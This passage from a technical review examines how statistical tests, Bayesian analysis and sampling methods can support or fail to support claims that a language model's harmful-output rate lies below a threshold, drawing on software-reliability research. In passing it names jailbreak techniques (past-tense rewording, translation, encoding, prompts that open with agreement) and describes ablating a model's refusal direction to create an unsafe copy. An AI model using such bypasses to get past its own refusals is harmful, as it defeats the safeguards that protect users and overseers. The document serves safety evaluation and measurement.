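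Zhou and colleagues apply e-values to audits in which the auditor looks for weak spots and chooses each case based on the previous results. The null hypothesis is that the model meets a performance target on every subgroup of inputs above a minimum size. The auditor bets against whichever subgroup looks worst. In one experiment, they audited a language-model system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories with low agreement.

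They report that such audits can reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. The running example would need more, because the target in the clinical experiment was 83 percent, and an exact test of whether a failure rate is below 17 percent needs only 17 trials without a failure.

Their results also show how a valid error rate can mislead. An auditor with a poor search strategy often passed systems that had a real weakness. The conclusion that this strategy wasn't finding failures was correct, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the system had no failures.

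### Whether old failures still count after a fix

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) studies retesting for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The utility wanted to show with 99 percent confidence that the software failed less than once in 1,000 demands. With a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 trials without a failure, one fewer than the exact test requires. If the software failed a trial, the developers had to fix the fault. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test.

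The proposal seems cautious because it doesn't count successful trials before the failure. Littlewood and Wright objected that it also ignores the failure, which may be a sign of poor development or an overly complex system. They suggested keeping a single record of all the trials. With one failure, that record must include 6,635 trials, no matter when the failure occurred.

| First failure on trial | Further clean trials if the old record counts | Further clean trials if testing starts afresh |
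|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 4,602 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 4,602 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,602 |

Counting the old record therefore requires a longer next test than starting over only if the failure came early. If it came late, the earlier successes more than offset the failure, and the next test is shorter. At the running example's 95 percent level, the two methods require equally long tests if the failure came on trial 1,747.

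Littlewood and Wright preferred to state the requirement as a forecast, such as a 99 percent probability of no failure in the next 46 demands. Meeting that requirement also takes 4,602 clean trials, but it takes 9,229 trials in total if one of them fails. Even if the failure comes on the last trial of the original test, the software needs 4,627 more clean trials. They prove that under this kind of requirement the next test is always longer than the last, provided the forecast covers more than one demand. Salako and Muhammad find a related pattern in conservative Bayesian inference, where the worst-case probability of future failure-free operation falls with each failure counted.

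The order of the trials also matters. The reactor's testers wanted to run the demands in batches, one accident scenario at a time. They would then have to finish the whole test before applying the rule, because the first failure in a sorted list may not be the first in a random order. AI developers who group prompts by category would have to do the same.

Counting the old record also protects better against repeated attempts. The next table uses the 95 percent level again and assumes that no fix changes the failure rate.

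| Failures before the last attempt | 1 in 1,000, starting afresh | 1 in 1,000, counting the record | 1 in 500, starting afresh | 1 in 500, counting the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Up to 1 | 9.7% | 7.6% | 0.50% | 0.29% |
| Up to 2 | 14.3% | 9.4% | 0.74% | 0.31% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 100% | about 0.3% |

Each percentage is the chance that the model has passed by that stage. If earlier results count in later tests, further attempts barely help a model whose failure rate is well above the threshold. But a model at the threshold can still pass by trying enough times, because the rule amounts to checking the p-value repeatedly.

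### When the fix changes the model

Littlewood and Wright give no credit for the repair itself, arguing that nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failure rate and that it may have been very little. But they concede that their model is not cautious enough, because it assumes that a repair never makes the software worse. They thought the possibility of a harmful repair would be hard to model and left the problem unsolved.

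That assumption is harder to accept for a language model. A developer often repairs one by training it further, which can change its responses to prompts unrelated to the original failure. The old version's successes may then be weak evidence about the new version, but a shorter test after a late failure would rely on them. E-values have the same limitation. If testing a safe version builds up $15 and that money is carried over to an unsafe version, it needs to grow by only a third for the unsafe version to pass.

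The test in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) could help detect such changes. It gives the same prompts to a baseline model and a changed one, scores both responses, and bets that their behaviour differs by more than a set tolerance. It reports a shift once the winnings reach 1/α. If it finds no shift, the test may have been too short, so the developer can't treat the result as proof that old trials still apply.

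A simpler solution is to test each version from scratch, without using evidence from earlier ones, and make each test stricter than the last. The developer could use an α of 2.5 percent for the first version and 1.25 percent for the second, and keep halving it for later versions. The first three tests would require 3,688, 4,380 and 5,073 clean trials. However many versions the developer tries, these error rates add up to less than 5 percent, so the chance that any unsafe version ever passes is also below 5 percent. Each test is also longer than the one before, as Littlewood and Wright wanted.

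The same rule applies when a developer tests several checkpoints, meaning copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If 20 checkpoints all have failure rates exactly at the threshold and each gets its own 2,995-trial test, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The developer has to count every checkpoint tested, including the ones it discards.

### Reusing the test prompts

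None of these corrections helps if the developer trains the model on the prompts it failed and then reruns the same prompts. Suppose a model fails on 3 of 3,000 prompts, and the developer trains it to refuse those three. If it learns nothing more general, its failure rate on new prompts is still about 1 in 1,000, but it will have no failures on the old set as long as its responses to the other prompts haven't changed. The exact test and the uniform-prior analysis will both pass the model, even though the rerun was almost certain to produce no failures whatever the model's failure rate on new prompts.

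The calculation is no longer valid because the trials no longer come from the distribution that the claim is about. Kaur distinguishes refusing particular wordings from avoiding harm however a request is phrased. Attackers have bypassed refusals tied to particular wordings by putting requests in the past tense, translating them or encoding them. Kaur therefore recommends that independent bodies keep test prompts under controlled access, and that developers also report how often attacks from families the model has not seen succeed.

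For each new version, the developer should draw fresh prompts from the stated distribution and keep them out of training. The prompts that exposed the original failures can still help check whether the fix worked, but those results should not be counted in n and k.

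## Can either approach support a claim about very rare failures?

Suppose the threshold is 1 failure in a million and the developer has run 10,000 trials without a failure. A model exactly at the threshold would produce that result 99 percent of the time, so the exact p-value is 0.99. If the prior puts all the unsafe probability at the threshold, the Bayes factor can't exceed 1/p, which is 1.01. If the prior instead spreads the probability evenly over the failure rates on each side of the threshold, the Bayes factor is about 10,000.

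As in the running example, the large factor comes from failure rates far above the limit. After 10,000 clean trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 3,340. Spreading the unsafe probability evenly from 1 in a million up to 1 puts more than 99.9 percent of it above that bound. The table shows what happens if the developer lowers the highest failure rate the prior allows and keeps the safe rates evenly spread.

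| Highest unsafe rate in the prior | Bayes factor after 10,000 clean trials | Probability of safety from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,051 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.05 | 51% |

A model that fails 1 time in 100,000 is ten times over the limit, but it would have about a 90 percent chance of completing 10,000 trials without a failure. To pass the exact test at the 5 percent level, the developer would need about 3 million clean trials. With a uniform prior, the 10,000 clean trials raise the probability that the failure rate is below the limit only from 0.0001 percent to 1 percent.

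### Kaur's boundary

Kaur works out how rare a failure can be before a test of affordable size stops being informative. The calculation compares an unsafe rate with a safe rate half as high, because a reduction of 50 percent is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim. Kaur puts the unsafe rate on top of the likelihood ratio. With the safe rate on top, the ratio for a clean run is

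[(1 − θ₀/2) / (1 − θ₀)]ⁿ ≈ e^(nθ₀/2)

The evidence therefore depends on nθ₀, the number of failures to expect at the threshold. In the example that number is 0.01, and the ratio is 1.005. Kaur gives the number of clean trials needed for larger ratios:

| Unsafe rate | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
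| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

At 1 in a million, the same formula gives about 1.4 million, 4.6 million and 9.2 million trials. These requirements are stricter than they may look when compared with an exact test. The ratio is roughly the square root of 1/p, so a ratio of 10 requires a p-value of about 1 percent.

Turning the formula round gives the boundary. If the developer can afford at most N trials, a clean run can favour the safe rate by a factor F only if the unsafe rate is above about

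2 × ln F / N

Kaur assumes that at most 100,000 trials are feasible. The boundary is then about 1 in 72,000 for a factor of 2 and about 1 in 22,000 for a factor of 10. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that the field require other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm falls below the boundary, since the true rates are largely unmeasured.

The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, and some developers can exceed it. OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4 Thinking covered about 700,000 conversations. A test of that size would move the boundary for a factor of 2 to about 1 in 505,000, still short of 1 in a million. Setting the safe rate at half the unsafe rate matters less, because the boundary would fall only by half even if a safe model never failed.

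Kaur also assumes approximately independent trials and a fixed grading rule. A stricter rule that counts borderline outputs would produce more failures and could lift a category above the boundary. But the claim would then cover a wider class of outputs, for which 1 in a million may be the wrong limit. Kaur calls the derivation "deliberately elementary", describes it as a special case of the result behind the rule of three, and claims no mathematical novelty. The derivation contributes a way for a developer to calculate, before testing, whether a run with no failures could support the intended claim.

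### One failure against a clean run

Kaur also asks how the evidence from one failure compares with the evidence from none. With the same two rates, one failure in n trials favours the unsafe rate by

2 × [(1 − θ₀) / (1 − θ₀/2)]ⁿ⁻¹

A clean run of n trials and a run with one failure are equally strong evidence when the unsafe rate is about 0.69/n. That rate is about 1 in 750 for AdvBench's 520 prompts and about 1 in 14,400 for 10,000 trials. At lower unsafe rates, the single failure is stronger evidence. With 10,000 trials and a threshold of 1 in a million, a clean run favours the safe rate by a factor of 1.005, while one failure favours the unsafe rate by a factor of 1.99. The developer would need nearly 1.4 million further clean trials to offset that failure.

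Above the crossing point, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure, and Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing benchmarks. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, a clean run on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, on a logarithmic scale. But a single failure then also favours the safe model, because about five failures would be expected at the unsafe rate. Kaur notes that a single failure switches from favouring the unsafe model to favouring the safe one at twice the crossing rate. For AdvBench, a clean run therefore outweighs a failure that favours the unsafe model only when the unsafe rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

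The factor of 2 also understates how strongly a failure can count against a safety claim, because it comes from comparing the safe model with one that fails only twice as often. A single failure in 10,000 trials is about 37 times more probable if the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 than if it is 1 in a million. An auditor could reject the claim of 1 in a million at the 1 percent level on that one failure, even though 10,000 trials are too few to support the claim.

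### Better tests instead of longer ones

A developer can cross the boundary with fewer trials if each trial distinguishes better between safe and unsafe models. Kaur considers red-team campaigns in which a tester adapts each attempt to the results of the last. Suppose a campaign would succeed against an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and against a safe one 10 percent of the time. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is 0.9/0.1, or 9, about the same as from 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign would instead succeed against a safe model 85 percent of the time, the ratio is only 1.5.

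These percentages are illustrative. To measure the first one, the developer needs to try the campaign on a positive control, a model known to be unsafe. The tester must also count each campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the prompts depend on one another.

Unlike the release test, the campaign provides evidence about whether a determined attacker can obtain a harmful output. If no campaign obtains one, the developer has still learned little about whether ordinary users will encounter a failure once in a million uses or once in 100,000.

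### The dispute over life-critical software

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing could not show that complex software met such a requirement.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than 10 copies of such a system.

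Other researchers had proposed two ways around the problem. One was to fit a trend to the failure rate as programmers removed bugs, and extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli applied this method to published data on six programs. For the first program, the trend reached the required rate after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug. The extrapolation also assumed that a trend fitted to frequent failures would continue at rates nobody had observed.

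The second proposal was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system's chance of failing in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. To show that a better set of versions fails independently, the developer would have to measure their joint failures, which are as rare as the system failures the developer wanted to avoid measuring.

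The same difficulty applies to a language model with an output filter. Suppose the model produces a harmful output once in 1,000 trials and the filter misses 1 in 1,000 harmful outputs in its own test set. Multiplying these rates gives a combined failure rate of 1 in a million. But the harmful outputs that the model still produces after training may be harder for the filter to recognise than those in the test set. If the filter misses 1 in 10 of them, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000. To show at the 5 percent level that the filter misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the model's own failures, the developer would need to collect 2,995 such failures, and the filter would have to catch them all. Collecting that many by ordinary sampling would take about 3 million trials, as many as testing the combined system directly.

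Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month in use, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They set this case aside because flight controls process 10 or more inputs a second. Language models are closer to the exception because a developer can run many copies at once, so three million trials may be expensive but can be finished in a reasonable time.

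Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that people query language models billions of times a day. A model that fails once in a million queries would fail about 1,000 times in a billion queries. If a regulator therefore set the limit at 1 in a billion, the exact test would require about 3 billion trials without a failure.

### What a Bayesian has to believe first

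The other 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods. For an observer who starts with a particular form of ignorance, software that has run without a failure has an even chance of running for as long again, just as 3,000 clean trials gave an even chance of 3,000 more. Such an observer must see a billion hours without a failure before giving the software even odds of running for another billion. If the goal is a million hours and the test will last only 1,000, the observer must essentially believe that the software will meet the goal before the test begins.

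The developer with 10,000 clean trials is in a similar position. If all the prior probability of an unsafe failure rate is at the threshold, the trials multiply the odds of safety by at most 1.01. To finish with a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, the developer must start with a probability of at least 94.9 percent. Conservative Bayesian inference has the same limit.

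A developer could avoid this limit by showing that models are either extremely safe or obviously unsafe. If every unsafe model had a failure rate of at least 1 in 1,000, then 10,000 trials without a failure would favour safety by a factor of more than 20,000. That assumption might be reasonable for a component that either works or is broken, but it is hard to defend for a language model, whose failure rate can take intermediate values. Angell and colleagues estimate that the probability of a harmful response ranges from about 5 in a trillion to almost one half, depending on the query.

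The remaining option is evidence from outside the test. Littlewood and Strigini examine several sources, beginning with the developer's past products. If the observer started with no opinion about the development process and all 18 earlier products met the requirement, the rule of succession gives a 95 percent probability that the next one will too. For a limit of 1 in a million, the developer would also have to know that each of those 18 models met the limit, which could take millions of graded uses per model. The calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products.

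Formal proof can support a stronger claim, since a correct proof covers every input. But it applies to a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, and either the proof or the description may be wrong. For a language model, the developer would also first need a formal definition of a harmful output.

Combining these sources helps modestly. A good record of past products supports a somewhat more favourable prior, and a test run without failures then raises the probability that the failure rate is below the threshold a little further. Littlewood and Strigini expected the combination to be better than testing alone but "not a dramatic improvement".

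Their argument concerns what a developer can show before release, and they accept that extremely reliable products exist. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but the evidence came from many copies in use. Engineers must sometimes approve a system before such a record exists. They then have to decide under uncertainty, because a short test can't demonstrate that level of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems, but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

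### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Some recent methods try to measure rare failures without waiting for them to occur. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful response to one particular query. They draw samples from a distribution where failures are common, then correct for the change in distribution.

They first showed that testing a single response to each request can miss harmful behavior. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks, and sampled 10,000 responses to each from five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable response, 1.6 percent of the requests produced a harmful response. After 10,000 samples, 74 percent had produced at least one. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1 to 27 percent.

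To avoid drawing so many samples, they make an unsafe copy of the model. They find a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with refusing requests, and partly remove it. The method then has three steps:

1. Sample responses from the unsafe copy and let a judge model mark the harmful ones.
2. Give each harmful response a weight, equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe copy.
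3. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of samples.

Suppose the original model responds harmfully once in 10,000 times, and the unsafe copy produces each of those harmful responses 1,000 times as often. In 500 samples, the copy will produce about 50 harmful responses, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate of the original model's failure rate is then 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful responses.

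Angell and colleagues report that their method matches the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But they could check it only against runs of 10,000 ordinary samples, and they left out queries that produced no harmful responses in those runs. The comparison therefore excluded the rarest failures, for which a developer would most want the method. An ordinary run of 10,000 samples could not confirm their estimate that Phi-4 responds harmfully to one query about 5 times in a trillion.

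The method estimates a rate but doesn't give an upper bound. Its estimates are correct on average over many repetitions, which is a frequentist property, but a single estimate can be far too low. Suppose a model gives one kind of harmful response 1 time in 100,000 and a second kind 1 time in 10,000. The unsafe copy gives the first kind often, but removing the refusal direction doesn't make the second kind more common. About 90 percent of 1,000-sample runs from the copy will include no responses of the second kind, and their estimates will be about 11 times too low. The other runs will give estimates that are much too high, which makes the average correct.

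A valid upper bound would need a proven limit on the weights. If no harmful response had a weight above M, the original model's rate could be at most M times the copy's rate. If the copy responds harmfully 10 percent of the time, M would have to be 1 in 100,000 to bound the original's rate at 1 in a million. A developer can't confirm that M is this low by looking at the sampled responses, because the responses that might exceed it are those the copy seldom produces. A Bayesian updating on the estimate would face the same problem, since the likelihood would have to account for the responses the copy missed.

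The method also requires access to the model's weights, which an outside auditor may not have, and it depends on the judge recognising harmful responses.

### From one query to many

A release claim concerns the average failure rate over all prompts, and small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the probability of failure. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful response was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28 percent with the worst rewrite.

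They then used the estimates for 30 percent of the rewrites to predict the highest risk among the other 70 percent, and reported that the predictions were accurate. They split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. Predicting the risk from new kinds of request would be harder.

Knowing the exact risk of each tested prompt wouldn't solve the problem if the danger lies in rare prompts. Suppose 1 prompt in a million always causes a failure and no other prompt ever does. The overall failure rate is 1 in a million, but a random set of 10,000 prompts has only about a 1 percent chance of including a dangerous one.

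Measuring an error rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million ordinary samples. Kim, Gu and colleagues reduced that number for mathematical errors. They tested three models on school mathematics problems generated from templates with varying numbers, and found that a few input values caused most of the failures. In one template, certain values, such as those that required multiplying 35 by 43, accounted for about 82 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's errors. By sampling such values more often, they needed up to 156 times fewer model calls.

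The approach suits templates, because the tester knows how often each value should occur and can check the answers. Harmful requests don't come from a known list of possible inputs. A developer who tests mainly the prompts that look dangerous still needs to know how common those prompts are in use and how often the model fails on the rest.

### Proving that a rate is not too low

Nazeri and colleagues criticise importance sampling for providing estimates without guarantees. Their own method gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful response to a fixed prompt, but showing that a failure rate is below a threshold requires an upper bound.

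A language model writes one token at a time, so its possible responses form a tree. The probability of a partial response is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. The algorithm searches the branches that look most likely to become harmful. When an automatic checker marks a partial response as harmful, the algorithm adds the whole probability of that branch to a running total and moves on, because it treats every continuation of a harmful response as harmful too.

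The total can never exceed the true rate, because it adds up the probabilities of separate branches that the model could produce. This holds however poorly the search chooses its branches, so the bound needs neither a confidence level nor a prior. The bound does depend on the checker. Three of the experiments used lists of forbidden words, so a warning that mentioned one of those words would count as harmful.

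In an experiment with Llama 3.2 3B and a prompt asking for the best ways to rob a bank, the lower bound reached 1.34 in a million at a temperature of 0.4. If the checker's verdicts are correct, the model's failure rate exceeds a limit of 1 in a million on that prompt at that temperature. The search generated only 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found nothing harmful and gave a 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval of 0 to 10 percent.

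At the other temperatures the lower bound was below 1 in a million, but that doesn't show that the model was safer there, because the search may have missed other harmful branches. Proving in the same way that the rate was below 1 in a million would require finding harmless responses that together made up more than 99.9999 percent of the probability, which is impractical for all but very short responses. A frequentist can use the lower bound to reject a safety claim about that prompt, and a Bayesian can use it to rule out every rate below it. For evidence that the rate is low, the developer still has to rely on the Clopper–Pearson upper bound or on a prior.

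## What if the tests are correlated, misgraded or unlike deployment?

The exact test and the Bayesian analysis both start from the binomial model, so they share its assumptions. If the trials are correlated, the grader misses failures, or real prompts differ from the test prompts, the p-value and the posterior probability are usually both wrong. A developer can't fix these problems by switching methods, although each method has its own way of allowing for them.

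### Correlated trials

Suppose the 3,000 clean trials in the running example came from 300 prompts, with 10 responses to each. Some prompts are more dangerous than others, so two responses to the same prompt are more alike than two responses to different prompts. The correlation ρ measures this. It is 0 if responses to the same prompt are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. With m responses per prompt, the variance of the observed failure rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

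design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Dividing 3,000 by 1.9 gives an effective sample size of 1,579, the number of independent trials that would estimate the failure rate with the same precision.

The design effect doesn't justify putting 1,579 into the exact test, because it describes only the variance, and the test depends on the probability of each possible count. If a run had two failures, both from the same prompt, dividing by 1.9 would leave 1.05 failures, and the binomial formula gives no probability for a fractional count.

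The beta-binomial model is sounder because it gives a probability for every count. It assumes that each prompt has its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution with mean θ and with ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). The probability that one prompt produces m responses without a failure is

[b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)]

With θ at 1 in 1,000 and ρ at 0.1, a is 0.009, b is 8.991, and this probability is 0.9930. Raising it to the power of 300 gives a p-value of 12 percent.

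| Correlation ρ | Effective trials | p-value from effective trials | p-value from beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 21% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 545 | 58% | 42% |
| 1 | 300 | 74% | 74% |

For a clean run, the shortcut is too cautious at moderate correlations, but under either method the developer's result is no longer significant at the 5 percent level. With a uniform prior on the average failure rate, the Bayesian probabilities that the model is unsafe are almost the same as the figures in the last column. The Bayes factor at ρ = 0.1 is about 7,200 instead of 19,117, which is still decisive on Jeffreys's scale.

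The developer can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because every prompt has the same result. They have to take ρ from other tests, give it a prior, or assume the worst and count each prompt once. It is simpler to draw 3,000 separate prompts at random and sample one response to each.

If a developer reports only how many prompts failed, readers can't work out the failure rate per response or estimate how correlated the failures are within prompts. The Claude 2 model card discussed earlier reports that 4 of 328 prompts were flagged, with five responses to each, but not how many responses were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent. The total would be 4 if each flagged prompt had a single harmful response, and 20 if all five were harmful, which would mean that failures were perfectly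 correlated within prompts.

### Doubts that grow with a clean run

Failures can also cluster in time, for example if an agent's first mistake leaves its working files in a bad state. Salako and Zhao study this with the Klotz model, which adds one quantity to the binomial model, the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. The probability of a clean run is then

(1 − θ) × [1 − (1 − λ)θ/(1 − θ)]ⁿ⁻¹

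If λ is one half, a model whose failure rate is exactly at the running example's threshold has a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 clean trials, up from 5 percent. The developer would need about 5,980 clean trials to bring that chance back down to 5 percent. If λ is 1, every trial repeats the first result, so the model has a 99.9 percent chance of a clean run of any length.

Few assessors would be sure that λ is 1 or able to rule it out completely. Salako and Zhao therefore use conservative Bayesian inference to find the lowest posterior confidence consistent with a small doubt about independence. Their three hypothetical assessors begin 60 to 83 percent confident that a reactor's safety software fails at most once in 10,000 demands. Each also assigns a 5 percent probability to positive correlation and 5 percent to negative. As clean trials accumulate, the lowest confidence rises to a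 peak and then falls towards zero. The possibility of negative correlation has no visible effect.

A simplified version with the running threshold shows why. Suppose a developer assigns a 50 percent probability to the model being safe and failing 1 time in 10,000, and 45 percent to it being unsafe and failing 1 time in 1,000, with independent trials in both cases. The developer assigns the remaining 5 percent to the model being unsafe and every trial in the test having the same result. The probability that the model is safe peaks at 85 percent after about 4,400 trials without a failure, then falls to 79 percent after 10,000 and 33 percent after 30,000. The safe model has only a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, so a faulty test becomes the more likely explanation.

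In a second paper, Salako and Zhao find that a run with no failures can then give less confidence in safety than a run with a few. In the simplified example, one failure in the middle of 10,000 trials raises the probability of safety from 79 to 99.9 percent, because it proves that the trials don't all have the same result.

The decline depends on the assumption that no safe model has a failure rate of exactly zero. Salako and Zhao report that preliminary results agree much better with the analysis that assumes independent trials if the prior allows for perfect software. But they also note that long runs without failures can occur because the tests are too easy or the checker doesn't detect failures. Both are concerns when testing a language model, and running more trials of the same kind can't rule out either one.

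### The average and the worst prompt

The binomial test remains valid when some prompts cause failures more often than others, provided the developer draws each prompt at random. But the test then concerns only the average failure rate, which may be the wrong quantity because an attacker can find the worst prompt and use it repeatedly.

In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate rate for every prompt. In one experiment, they gave gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set. Each prompt told the model to begin with a sentence agreeing to help. They sampled responses to each prompt repeatedly, gave each prompt's refusal rate a Jeffreys prior, and updated it with that prompt's results. They then drew 10,000 values from each posterior to get a distribution for any summary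 of the 100 rates, including the average and the minimum.

The model probably refused most of the prompts more than 95 percent of the time. But with probability 0.9, it refused at least one of them less than 2 percent of the time, so someone who used that prompt would get a harmful response on almost every attempt. The average refusal rate can't reveal such a prompt, because it would still be about 99 percent if the model always refused the other 99.

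Showing that the failure rate is below a limit on every prompt takes many more responses than showing that the average is. To show with exact tests that each of 100 prompts has a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a developer would need 2,995 clean responses to each, or 299,500 in all. α needs no correction because every test must pass, as explained earlier for harm categories. With independent uniform priors, the developer would need 7,571 clean responses per prompt to reach a 95 percent probability that all 100 rates are below the limit. Both results apply only to the 100 prompts tested.

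Kher and colleagues reduce the number of queries needed by choosing, for each new query, the prompt whose result is expected to reduce their uncertainty most. As with early stopping, this rule doesn't invalidate the posterior. On JailbreakBench, the method saved no queries when they estimated how many prompts had refusal rates above 95 percent. It saved 54 to 84 percent of the queries when they lowered that cut-off to 80 percent or below.

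When estimating an average failure rate, testing new prompts is also usually more informative than spending the same number of queries on repeated samples. Repeated sampling is useful for finding prompts that sometimes fail. A prompt with a 5 percent failure rate has an 86 percent chance of showing no failure in three samples, but only a 0.6 percent chance in 100. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four models on about 225 prompts and found that they looked similar with three samples per prompt but differed with more. Taking only three samples per prompt makes the estimated average noisier but doesn't bias it downwards.

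Broadwater's calibration experiment also shows that a model's failure rate depends on how the developer runs it. With the same prompts, the failure rate rose from about 5.5 percent at a temperature of 0 to 7.6 percent at a temperature of 1. A developer who tests the model at one setting and releases it at another has changed the distribution that the claim is about.

### Graders that miss failures or raise false alarms

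A grader can make two kinds of mistake. Let s be the share of failures that it catches and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The probability that it flags a random output is then

flag rate = f + (s − f) × θ

Suppose the grader catches 80 percent of failures and never flags a success as a failure. A model that fails at the threshold rate of 1 in 1,000 would then be flagged, on average, in only 8 of every 10,000 trials. A test at the 5 percent level would therefore need 3,744 trials with no flagged failures, up from 2,995 with a perfect grader.

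False alarms can make a safe model fail the test. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs, a perfect model gets about three flags in 3,000 trials and has only a 5 percent chance of getting none. The developer could instead test whether the flag rate is below the rate expected at the threshold, which is 0.18 percent for a grader that also misses failures. This takes about 14,170 trials with up to 17 flags allowed, and even a perfect model would pass only about 81 percent of the time. Having people check the few flagged outputs is cheaper. This removes the false alarms but doesn't recover the missed failures.

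These plans treat s and f as known. In practice the developer estimates them from outputs that people have labelled, and Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, add that uncertainty to a frequentist test. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the grader on a small human-labelled set and estimate s and f.
2. Put the estimates into the formula above, with θ at the threshold, to find the flag rate expected from a model exactly at the limit.
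3. Subtract a margin that allows for chance variation in the large test and in both estimates.
4. Pass the model if the grader's flag rate on the large test is below the result.

The margin at the 5 percent level is 1.645 times the square root of

q(1 − q)/n + θ₀² × s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ₀)² × f(1 − f)/n₀

Here q is the expected flag rate from step 2, n is the size of the large test, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of labelled failures and labelled harmless outputs. Suppose the grader with both faults scores 100,000 outputs, and the developer estimated its errors from 100 failures and 10,000 harmless outputs. The model could have up to 157 flags if the error rates were known exactly, but it can have only 123 with the full margin. A perfect model would average 100 flags, so the full margin leaves a safe model only 23 flags above that average instead of 57. Nearly all of this reduction comes from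 uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, because that rate applies to almost every output.

Feng and colleagues prove that the noisy test has more power than human labels alone only if the grader is good enough. They also report a large gap between their practical test and one with known error rates. Their main illustration uses a threshold of 25 percent, and the method needs more care at 1 in 1,000. The margin relies on the normal approximation, so if the labelled set contains no false alarms, the margin includes no uncertainty about the false-alarm rate f. The simplest normal interval has a similar problem, because it shrinks to zero width when a test finds no failures.

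A developer can avoid this with a worst-case bound. Suppose the grader caught 80 of 100 known failures. The developer can allot half of the 5 percent error to a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on s, which is 70.8 percent, and half to the test itself, which then requires 5,207 clean trials. The developer need not allow for false alarms, because they can only add flags and make a clean run less likely.

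A Bayesian analysis treats s as another unknown. With uniform priors for both s and the failure rate, the same 80 catches out of 100 raise the requirement only to about 3,800 clean trials. The Bayesian analysis averages over the plausible values of s, while the frequentist bound must hold even if s is close to its lowest plausible value.

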